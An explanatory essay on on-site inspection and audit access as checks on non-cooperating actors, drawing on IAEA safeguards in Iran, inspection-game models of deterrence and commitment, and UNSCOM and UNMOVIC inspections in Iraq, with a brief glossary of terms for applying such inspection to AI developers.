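# On-site inspection and audit access as checks on non-cooperating actors

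## What is on-site verification, and when is an actor non-cooperating?

On-site inspection is a visit by outsiders to the place where a regulated activity happens, to check it directly. Governments inspect factories, banks and exporters, and treaty bodies inspect states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has inspected states since its founding in 1957, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from its work. Inspectors can enter a site and still learn very little, because the inspected party nearly always knows the site better than they do and usually controls access to it.

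A workshop in Tehran illustrates the difference. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that the Kalaye Electric Company had made parts there for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, but denied that anyone had tested the machines with nuclear material. When IAEA inspectors came in March, Iran kept one building shut, saying that it was a store and that no keys were available. In May the inspectors saw the whole workshop but could not take environmental samples, which are swipes of dust that can reveal microscopic particles of uranium. In June, CBS News reported, they came for samples and were turned away. Iran allowed sampling in August, after substantial alterations to the premises. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory, and in October Iran admitted that it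 had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. The rest of this account comes from three IAEA reports titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued in June, August and November 2003.

The inspectors had full access to the workshop in May, but Iran did not let them take samples, the evidence that mattered, until three months later. Iran's original account did not hold up for long after the results came back, although the samples did not settle everything. Iran attributed the particles to contamination on imported parts, and the IAEA was still tracing their origin in November.

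### Monitoring, verification and the forms of access

*Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's essay on arms control, separates monitoring from verification, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification is a political judgment on whether a party is meeting that obligation. Swiping dust at Kalaye was monitoring, while verification was deciding that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, under which a state reports its nuclear material and lets the IAEA check it. On these definitions, "on-site verification" is a slightly misleading phrase, since the judgment is made later and elsewhere. Inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", according to Ifft, because this makes fieldwork less confrontational and because a sound judgment may need information that nobody could see at that site on that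 day.

A routine visit, one of several forms of access, is a planned inspection of a declared site (one that the inspected party has reported) within an agreed scope. Rich Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme in the 1990s, explained in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that routine inspectors could go only to specified "strategic points" within declared facilities. Inspection time is also limited. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a reactor can be subject to at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector.

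A short-notice visit leaves the host less time to prepare. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens the IAEA's access, the agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. The minimum drops to two hours for a place on a site where inspectors are already working. At some plants, the operator also files "mailbox declarations", entering each day's receipts, production and shipments into a secure electronic mailbox. An inspector who then arrives at short notice can check figures the operator has already committed to.

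Resident presence means inspectors or officials stay permanently, either at the site or in the host country. They can detect things that visiting inspectors cannot. Hooper complained that states often reported shipments of nuclear material in a form that only continuously present inspectors could realistically have checked. A liaison office is a weaker form of resident presence, because its staff live in the host country and deal with its authorities but may have no right to enter a plant.

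Audit access is the right to see records, systems and staff, whether or not the auditor is on the premises. Hooper treated all of traditional nuclear safeguards as an audit. Plant operators keep accounts of material received, shipped and held, and inspectors test those accounts much as a financial auditor tests a company's statements. Such an auditor can say whether the entries are correct, but has much less evidence for judging whether they are complete.

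### Four kinds of non-cooperation

A non-cooperating actor either refuses inspection or admits inspectors while withholding what they need. This definition covers four different situations, and Iran provides an example of each, which suggests that the labels are better applied to an actor's conduct at a particular moment than to the actor itself.

Refusal is the plainest form of non-cooperation. According to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, North Korea had given the agency no access to any location since April 2009. In the current case, Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency,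 Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). A state can refuse for reasons other than guilt, but inspectors face the same difficulty either way. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but no other facility, according to Arab News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far short of the 90% needed for a bomb, but the agency can no longer say where that material is.

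When an actor refuses access, evidence has to come from satellite images, suppliers' records, tips from other governments, and the last inventory that inspectors confirmed. These sources can show that a building has gone up or that a truck has left, but weighing a cylinder requires access to the site. The refusal is itself evidence, though weak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, wrote in the same issue as Hooper that reluctance to cooperate gives early warning of *possible* non-compliance.

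Some non-cooperating actors admit inspectors but conceal what they are looking for. Inspectors then need evidence that the host cannot easily alter, and a claim specific enough for that evidence to contradict. The dust at Kalaye was evidence of this sort, and so was a discrepancy in weight. When inspectors examined two small cylinders of imported uranium gas in 2003, 1.9 kilograms were missing. Iranian officials first blamed leaking valves, then admitted in October that the gas had gone into the centrifuge tests. Early that month inspectors also heard that Iran had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, but the machines were in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and Iran produced them at the end of the month. The agency's centrifuge experts also drew on their engineering knowledge, judging that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz, its new enrichment plant, from published papers and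 computer simulation alone.

An actor can also cooperate formally while limiting what inspectors may do. In January 2004 Iran let inspectors into workshops that had made centrifuge parts but barred them from using IAEA cameras or their own electronic equipment, according to an internal agency document described in the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says*. Iran had called the access unrestricted.

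A host can limit the scope of an inspection in good faith. The Additional Protocol provides for managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect commercial secrets, safety or knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. U.S. law also withholds pricing, personnel and research data, among other things, from IAEA inspectors unless the Protocol requires them (*22 USC 8122*). The difference between a legitimate limit and an obstructive one seems to be whether the inspector can still answer the question that prompted the visit. The Protocol applies roughly the same test, since managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance. Evidence of non-cooperation should therefore include a record of what the inspection team asked for, what the host denied, and what the host offered instead.

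Whether Iran had to open the Kalaye workshop depended on what had gone on inside. Iran at first argued that it had no duty to allow sampling without an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA agreed in June that a workshop making centrifuge parts was not a facility that Iran had to declare. After the October admission, the agency concluded that Iran should have declared it, because the equipment there had been capable of separating isotopes on a pilot scale.

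In the remaining situation, an actor cannot account for its own past. In August 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had found traces of an old series of uranium experiments, but that the laboratory and the section it belonged to no longer existed. Waste from other experiments had gone to a disposal site near Qom, where the agency said in June that it could not verify it. There were no detailed technical or accounting reports for the centrifuge tests, and the man who had run the research offered his personal notebooks instead. An actor in this position may be willing to help, but lost records and hidden records look the same to an outsider. Inspectors have to reconstruct the history from shipping documents, suppliers' files, waste and interviews, and then say how large a gap remains. Someone, usually at the political level, must decide how large a gap is tolerable, because an inspectorate that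 insists on closing every gap may never finish, even when the state is honest.

### Three tests of real compliance

If inspectors can be misled in all these ways, we need evidence other than their own reports to show that inspection works. Three kinds can do this. Suppose a labour inspectorate visits factories to check that dangerous machines have guards.

One way to test whether inspectors saw correctly is to compare their findings with a later record of what was true at the time, such as a maintenance log released in a lawsuit, a government archive, or a confession. This is the most direct test, but such records take time to emerge and often never do. They also need checking if the inspected party wrote them. Iran's disclosures of October 2003, for example, revealed much that earlier visits had missed, but they were still Iran's own account.

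Another test is whether behaviour measurably changes. Inspectors' visits should lead factories to run more machines with their guards on, even on days when nobody expects an inspector. The change has to be compared with that in similar factories that received no visits, because otherwise a general improvement in the industry would look like a result of the inspections.

The last is an outcome, in this case fewer crushed hands. Outcomes matter most because they are the purpose of the rule. But they also change for other reasons, such as new machinery or fewer orders, and for some rules, such as a ban on nuclear weapons, the relevant outcome is an event that may not happen for decades even if states cheat.

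A clean inspection report passes none of these tests. ElBaradei noted that an inspection can confirm only that nothing irregular *appears* to be going on at one place at one time. Hooper explained this in statistical terms. Inspectors test the hypothesis that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, and finding nothing means only that they have no reason to reject it. He noted that in 25 years of comprehensive safeguards the IAEA had never detected a diversion of material under its supervision, yet Iraq had built a separate, undeclared programme in that time. Ifft therefore advises international bodies to be more willing to declare a state in breach than to certify it as compliant.

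A clean inspection report is stronger evidence of compliance when the visits were more likely to expose cheating. Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating, and honest states always receive clean reports. If its visits would expose cheating 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance that the state is cheating to about 8%. If the cheating happens at an undeclared site and the visits would expose it only 10% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance only to about 28%, even if the inspectors are equally diligent.

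Nearly all the evidence on whether inspection makes actors comply also has a selection problem, because those who accept inspection may be those who would have complied anyway. Actors with a good record have the most to gain from showing it, and ElBaradei observed that states join inspection regimes partly to demonstrate their compliance. He also observed that the two-party agreements of the late Cold War presumed good faith on both sides.

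Selection can make inspections appear to have a large effect when they have none. Suppose that, of 100 factories, half would follow the rules with or without inspection and half would break them either way. If 40 of the compliant factories and 10 of the others volunteer for inspection, 80% of the inspected factories will comply, compared with 20% of the rest. That is a gap of 60 percentage points, although the visits changed nobody's conduct. The bias can also run the other way. If inspectors go where they already suspect trouble, the inspected factories will look worse than the others even if the visits improve compliance. The best remedy is to choose inspection targets by lottery. Where that is impossible, researchers look for a rule change that imposed inspection on some actors for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Such evidence exists for factories and firms but is very scarce for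 states, because a state can usually refuse inspection.

### Terms for the AI cases

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have also begun to admit outsiders, including evaluators embedded in the company, whose checks might involve training runs, weights, checkpoints and compute. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or trains an existing one further, by adjusting its weights. These are the numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model responds to an input, so anyone who copies them has, for practical purposes, copied the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. A series of checkpoints can serve as a partial history of the run, and a developer that has deleted them may struggle to account for its past, much as Iran did. Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses, counted in floating-point operations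 (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

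## Why would an actor with something to hide admit inspectors, and what keeps it from cheating?

An actor with something to hide has a reason to admit inspectors when refusing them would probably hurt it more than the inspection would. Whether it then stops cheating depends on how much it gains by cheating, how likely the inspectors are to detect it, and what happens if they do. Game theorists combine these factors in a model called an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work on such games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections.

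### When compliance pays

Suppose that a violator gains g if nobody detects the violation and loses F if an inspector does. Complying brings neither gain nor loss. An inspection takes place with probability p, and an inspection that takes place detects a violation with probability d, so the overall chance of detection is pd. A violator can then expect

(1 − pd)g − pdF

Compliance pays when this amount is zero or less, which is the same as

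pd ≥ g / (g + F)

Avenhaus reaches the same condition for a state under an arms control treaty, but writes it in terms of the chance that a violation goes undetected.

If g = 1 and F = 4, a violator stands to lose four times what it could gain, and the chance of detection must be at least 20% to deter it. If an inspection detects a violation 40% of the time (d = 0.4), inspections must take place at least half the time, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If d is only 0.15, the chance of detection is 15% even when an inspection is certain, so no frequency of visits will deter the violator.

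A second visit may not help, because d is often low for a reason that does not change between visits, such as a locked building or a ban on taking samples. The second team then misses what the first team missed. If each visit instead had an independent 15% chance of detecting the violation, two visits would detect it about 28% of the time, which would be enough.

The access quality needed to deter cheating therefore depends on the penalty, and vice versa. If d stays at 0.15, the penalty would have to rise from 4 to about 5.7 before even certain inspection could deter cheating. With no penalty, the right-hand side of the condition equals 1, so only certain detection deters it.

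The same numbers can be used to work out when a cheat will let inspectors in. Suppose it is already cheating when the inspection team asks for access. If it refuses, it keeps g but incurs a penalty R in suspicion, sanctions or lost trade. If it admits the team, it expects (1 − d)g − dF. It does better to admit the team when R is greater than d(g + F), which is 0.75 for the weak inspection (d = 0.15) and 2 for the stronger one (d = 0.4). So a cheat will accept a weak inspection to avoid a fairly small penalty for refusing, but will resist a strong one unless the penalty is large. Iran's conduct at the Kalaye workshop in 2003 is at least consistent with this, since it let inspectors walk through in May but put off sampling until August. An inspectorate that improves its methods without raising the penalty for refusing may therefore be refused more often.

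### Penalties, inspection rates and commitment

So far the inspector has been free to set p at any level, but inspections cost money, and an inspector who expects to find nothing has little reason to make them. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this changes the effect of penalties. He compared a person deciding whether to go out in the rain with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain does not depend on what people do, but the police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that an opponent, like the weather, will not react.

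In his game, no fixed pair of choices can last. If the police always patrol, drivers slow down. The police then stop patrolling, drivers speed up, and the patrols return. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random. Drivers speed often enough to make the police indifferent between patrolling and staying away, and the police patrol often enough to make drivers indifferent about speeding. The rate of speeding therefore depends on the police's payoffs, and the rate of patrolling depends on the drivers' payoffs. When a legislature raises the fine, drivers slow down at first, the police respond by patrolling less, and speeding eventually returns to its old level.

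Suppose that, in the earlier example, making an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a violation is worth 10 more than missing it. With d = 0.4, an inspection is worth making if the violation rate is above 25%, because 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 1. The equilibrium violation rate is therefore 25%. If F rises from 4 to 9, the inspection rate that keeps the violator indifferent falls from 50% to 25%, but the violation rate stays at 25%. If better access instead doubles d to 0.8 while F remains at 4, the inspection rate again falls to 25%, but the violation rate also falls, to 12.5%, because each inspection is more worthwhile.

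Tsebelis applied his result to traffic, regulated industries and economic sanctions, and concluded that a government that wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's incentives. His empirical support was thin, and he acknowledged that it was indirect. It came mainly from Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But the evidence could also be weak if penalties do deter crime and the effect is hard to measure. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis got the same result from two more models, but noted that other models of the game between police and public lead to different conclusions.

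*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Avenhaus describes a model of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport in which the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare is €2, the fine €40 and a check costs €1, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% do not pay. Doubling the fine halves both figures, because a larger fine also gives the operator more reason to inspect. Tsebelis's result holds only when a penalty hurts the violator without rewarding the inspector.

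Under the model, fines should also exactly cover the cost of inspection. In 1997, however, Munich's city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. A larger fine would not solve that problem.

An inspector can avoid Tsebelis's result by committing to an inspection rate and giving up the option of lowering it later, which game theorists call "inspector leadership". In Maschler's 1966 model, which von Stengel extends in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector announces the probability of an inspection, then decides whether to inspect using a "roulette wheel" or some other device that the inspectee can verify. The inspectee knows the probability but not whether an inspector will come today. In the example with d = 0.4 and F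 = 4, committing to a rate just above 50% makes compliance the better choice every time. The violation rate falls from 25% to zero, with almost no change in the inspection rate.

The table below gives the results for the cases above, with g = 1 and the inspector's payoffs unchanged. In the first row, deterrence is impossible. In the second, a heavier penalty reduces violations even without a commitment, because the actor can now be deterred.

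| Detection chance (d) | Penalty (F) | Inspection rate | Violation rate without commitment | Violation rate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 9 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 9 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

It is hard for an inspector to keep a promise to inspect, because it must pay for inspections that never find anything, and whoever controls the budget will be tempted to cut them. An inspectorate can resist those cuts better if a treaty or statute fixes its visits than if it must justify each visit by its results.

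A limit on visits also weakens the commitment. In von Stengel's version of the game, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits and obeys the rules only while some remain. Suppose a year has four quarters and one inspection, which always detects a violation committed in the same quarter, with g = 1 and F = 4 as before. Under his formulas, the inspector has a 12.5% chance of using the visit in each of the first three quarters and a 62.5% chance of saving it for the last. If the visit comes early, which happens 37.5% of the time, the inspectee can cheat safely for the rest of the year. The inspector tends to wait because only an unused visit deters cheating. Annual limits on inspection, such as the IAEA's maximum of 50 person-days at a reactor, could create a similar problem if the host can tell that the allowance has run out.

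Inspectors can also accuse an honest party by mistake. Suppose that 10% of inspections produce a false alarm and that each false alarm lowers an honest inspectee's payoff by 2. Complying then also carries an expected loss, so the inspection rate needed in the example rises from 50% to about 56%. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) accordingly presents the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. An inspector who treats small discrepancies as violations will detect more cheating but also accuse more honest parties. When Avenhaus lets the inspector choose a false-alarm rate and announce it credibly, the inspectee again obeys the rules. A useful commitment therefore covers both how often the inspector will visit and how they will judge the evidence.

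### What a random sample can reach

Few inspectorates can visit every site, so in practice p often comes from sampling. Suppose that there are N declared sites, that v of them are in violation, and that inspectors choose n at random. The chance that they visit at least one violator is

1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take 100 declared sites, of which 5 are in violation, and 20 visits. The inspectors miss every violator only if all five are among the 80 sites that they do not visit, and the chance of that is

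80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

They therefore have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one violator.

Inspectors can visit a violating site and miss the violation. If a visit to one of the five violating sites detects the violation 40% of the time, the chance of detecting at least one drops to about 34%. Whether this deters anyone depends on who owns the sites. If one state runs all 100, gains 1 from the whole scheme and loses 4 if inspectors expose any part of it, then 34% is well above the 20% needed for deterrence. If each site has a separate owner with the same gain and penalty, each violator faces a 20% chance of a visit and a 40% chance of detection if visited, or 8% overall, so none has reason to stop.

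Inspectors can do better by visiting some sites more often than others. Drawing on work on arms control, Avenhaus notes that they should concentrate their effort where violations are most profitable, although violations will also be concentrated there.

Inspectors draw their sample from a list that the inspected party wrote, so an undeclared site has no chance of a visit, whether they visit 20 declared sites or all 100. Making 40 visits would raise the chance of reaching a declared site in violation from 68% to about 93%, but it would also give a determined cheat more reason to move the activity to an undeclared site.

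### Access that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even an honest actor might not welcome an inspection that could clear it, because access good enough to verify a state's promises may also reveal enough to help another state attack it. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns the base's layout and how well it is defended.

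Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could secretly build up its arms, and the other could respond by attacking or building up its own. Both would save money by agreeing that the first state will not arm. The agreement lasts only if it meets two requirements. The transparency requirement, which is close to the condition in the inspection game, is that the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. The security requirement is that the monitoring state must learn so little of military value that it would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both states, even if the inspected state fully intends to comply.

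This is again a commitment problem. The monitoring state may promise to use the information only for verification, but it cannot unlearn the location of an air-defence battery. Coe and Vaynman find that without this problem, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open itself further until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They leave out the budgetary cost of inspections, which they regard as negligible next to the cost of arming or war.

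The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must check and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production requires a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weapons work is smaller and quicker, and could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more of the state's secrets to be equally confident of compliance. The trade-off is also milder in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the government.

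Between the two world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship and thought inspection unnecessary. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted, partly to hide weakness rather than a violation. Inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and if France had seen how few stocks Britain held, it might have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

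The negotiations that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, show how narrowing inspectors' access can make a deal possible. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites either. They later proposed access to one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this arrangement, but both sides judged it good enough.

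The historical cases are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how often it is decisive. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that arming better-designed inspections would have prevented. The risk that inspections pose is also hard to separate from leaders' willingness to accept it. Soviet leaders came to regard their military's objections as largely bureaucratic, so their view of the danger changed as well as the procedures. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in the later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), arguing that the uncertainty that follows a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

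Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect the state and report only whether it is complying. This works if both sides trust the third party to keep everything else it learns secret. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after the Gulf War to a fear that the visits would help the United States overthrow the Iraqi government. Where such a fear is plausible, threatening a larger penalty for refusal may not be enough to persuade a state to admit inspectors.

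### Help or punishment

The discussion so far has assumed that violators break the rules because they gain from it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes rejected this assumption for most treaties. They gave the best-known version of the managerial view of compliance, which holds that states usually intend to keep their agreements and that most failures have other causes. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the staff or money to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed since it signed. In this view, the remedy is to settle disputes, provide technical and financial help, and make each party's conduct more visible to the others.

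Members of this school are skeptical of punishment. Retaliation is costly, it can hurt states that have complied, and the punishing state may lose a partner it will need later. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and such sanctions usually work best against weak countries, so other states have reason to doubt their legitimacy.

The enforcement view starts from the temptation to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the managerial school's finding that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement seems to have played little part. But they objected to the inference that enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway.

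A high compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing a treaty's "depth", which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They use the analogy of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. She counts few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

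A model of two countries illustrates the connection. Without an agreement, each would charge tariffs of 100%. If one breaks the agreement, the other punishes it by raising tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These percentages depend on the model's inputs, but the pattern also appears in the inspection game, where a larger g raises the necessary chance of detection. With F fixed at 4, that chance is 20% when g is 1 and 50% when g is 4.

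The managerial school can reply that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with international agreements, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On compliance*. They held that the claim that states violate agreements whenever it suits them is no more a statement of fact than the claim that they generally comply. This problem partly applies to Downs and colleagues, because measuring depth requires estimating what a state would have done without the treaty, and they admit that the available estimates are crude. But the objection also weakens the managerial case, which relies on a good record of compliance to show that enforcement matters little.

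The two views disagree most sharply about whether detection deters without punishment. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, the Chayeses argue that a high probability of discovery would deter a deliberate violator even without the prospect of sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating. This is wrong in the inspection game as it stands, because without a penalty (F = 0), a violator who faces a 90% chance of detection still has a 10% chance of gaining something and nothing to lose. But many violations need a large investment before they bring any benefit. If cheating requires an investment of 0.3 and gains 1 when it succeeds, a 70% chance of detection is enough to deter it without any penalty. Transparency alone may therefore deter a state from building a secret enrichment plant that it would have to abandon on discovery. It is less likely to deter a violation that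 takes little investment or time, such as copying a file.

The better approach also depends on why an actor is failing to comply, which an inspector often cannot tell at first. An actor that has lost its records may need technical help, and punishment will not recover them, but one that is concealing records can accept the same help and use the time to destroy evidence. Field experiments on firms can directly compare the effects of visits and penalties, but treaty bodies can rarely run such tests. They can still offer help with a deadline and say in advance what will happen if the records do not appear. An honest actor then loses little if the deadline is realistic, while a dishonest one faces consequences for delaying.

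## What did inspectors find and miss in states that resisted them?

Iraq offers the fullest check on inspectors' findings, because after the 2003 invasion the occupying powers searched the country, read its archives and questioned its weapons scientists. UN inspectors had worked there from 1991 to 1998, and again for less than four months from November 2002. Syria is becoming a second such case, since the government that misled inspectors fell in December 2024. North Korea and Iran are harder to judge because both governments are still in place and keep inspectors out of most or all of their nuclear sites.

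### UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear programme. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq at first rejected the inspection rules and accepted them in May 1991 only under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of more military action.

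Under these rules inspectors could enter any site, declared or undeclared, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could copy documents, interview staff, take samples, install cameras and fly over the country. Before a surprise visit, a team studied a map drawn from aerial photographs, then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts would not guess the destination. On arrival the inspectors usually told the workers to stay until the search was over, while helicopter crews watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment.

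UNSCOM also had a permanent base, the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, in a former hotel. The centre had laboratories for chemical and biological samples, and an operations room where staff used closed-circuit cameras to watch dozens of dual-use factories, which could make either ordinary goods or weapons.

Inspectors with the right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. Iraq had to declare all its banned weapons and facilities, but its first declarations were incomplete and misleading. UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments, and some replied with information about sites that Iraq had left out. Governments would not let UNSCOM's staff keep satellite photographs, so from September 1991 UNSCOM used an American U-2 spy plane to photograph places it chose. Informants also helped, including one who explained in June 1991 that some giant saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled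 American analysts were parts of calutrons. These machines use powerful magnets to enrich uranium, a method that had been almost forgotten.

Some of the best evidence inspectors found was in documents. In September 1991 they searched a building in Baghdad and found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon. When the 44 team members refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days.

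By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients. It also accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union.

Iraq hid its biological programme for longer. It claimed that only 10 scientists had worked on it and that their research was defensive. UNSCOM noticed that the staff list had senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. Inspectors also had doubts about Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. According to Tucker, its spray drier produced particles too fine to settle on crops, but about the right size to stay in the air and reach deep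 into the lungs. Inspectors had been visiting Al Hakam since 1991, but UNSCOM did not blow it up until June 1996, after documents had confirmed its real purpose.

In July 1995, after UNSCOM had shown that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, Iraq admitted to making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents stored in crates on a farm. The inspectors had exposed the programme before the defection, but they had not learned that Iraq had put the agents into weapons.

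### Obstruction and withdrawal

Tucker calls Iraq's usual response "cheat and retreat". When inspectors proved a declaration false, Iraq admitted only what they had proved and said the new account was complete. For example, it described a uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya as a test site for electrical transformers, and abandoned this story only gradually. Over time its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq was telling inspectors what it thought they already knew. A declaration that matches an inspector's information is weak evidence of honesty if the inspected party can guess that information.

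Iraqi officials were usually cordial at declared sites but could turn hostile when a team arrived at a site they wanted to hide. They later restricted visits to "sensitive" sites and presidential palaces, and for a time banned American inspectors. At the end of October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether, then gave way in November when the United States and Britain were about to bomb. In December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff on 16 December, hours before American and British air strikes began, and Iraq did not let the staff return.

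Press reports in January 1999 said that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's leaders. UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, acknowledged in *Observations and Lessons Learned* a "strong perception" that some governments had compromised UNSCOM. The scandal supported Iraq's complaint that inspectors were gathering information for its enemies, the danger that Coe and Vaynman identified in their model.

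### What the later record showed

The Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999. UNMOVIC employed its own staff, whereas governments had lent and paid for almost all of UNSCOM's staff. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and admitted it in November 2002, as American forces were gathering for an invasion. UNMOVIC's teams made 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003. No inspector had previously visited 88 of those sites.

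Inspectors in Iraq found a few empty chemical warheads and a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, that had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in tests. Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under supervision before the inspectors left. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, said afterwards that his teams had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Neither man claimed that the work was complete, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

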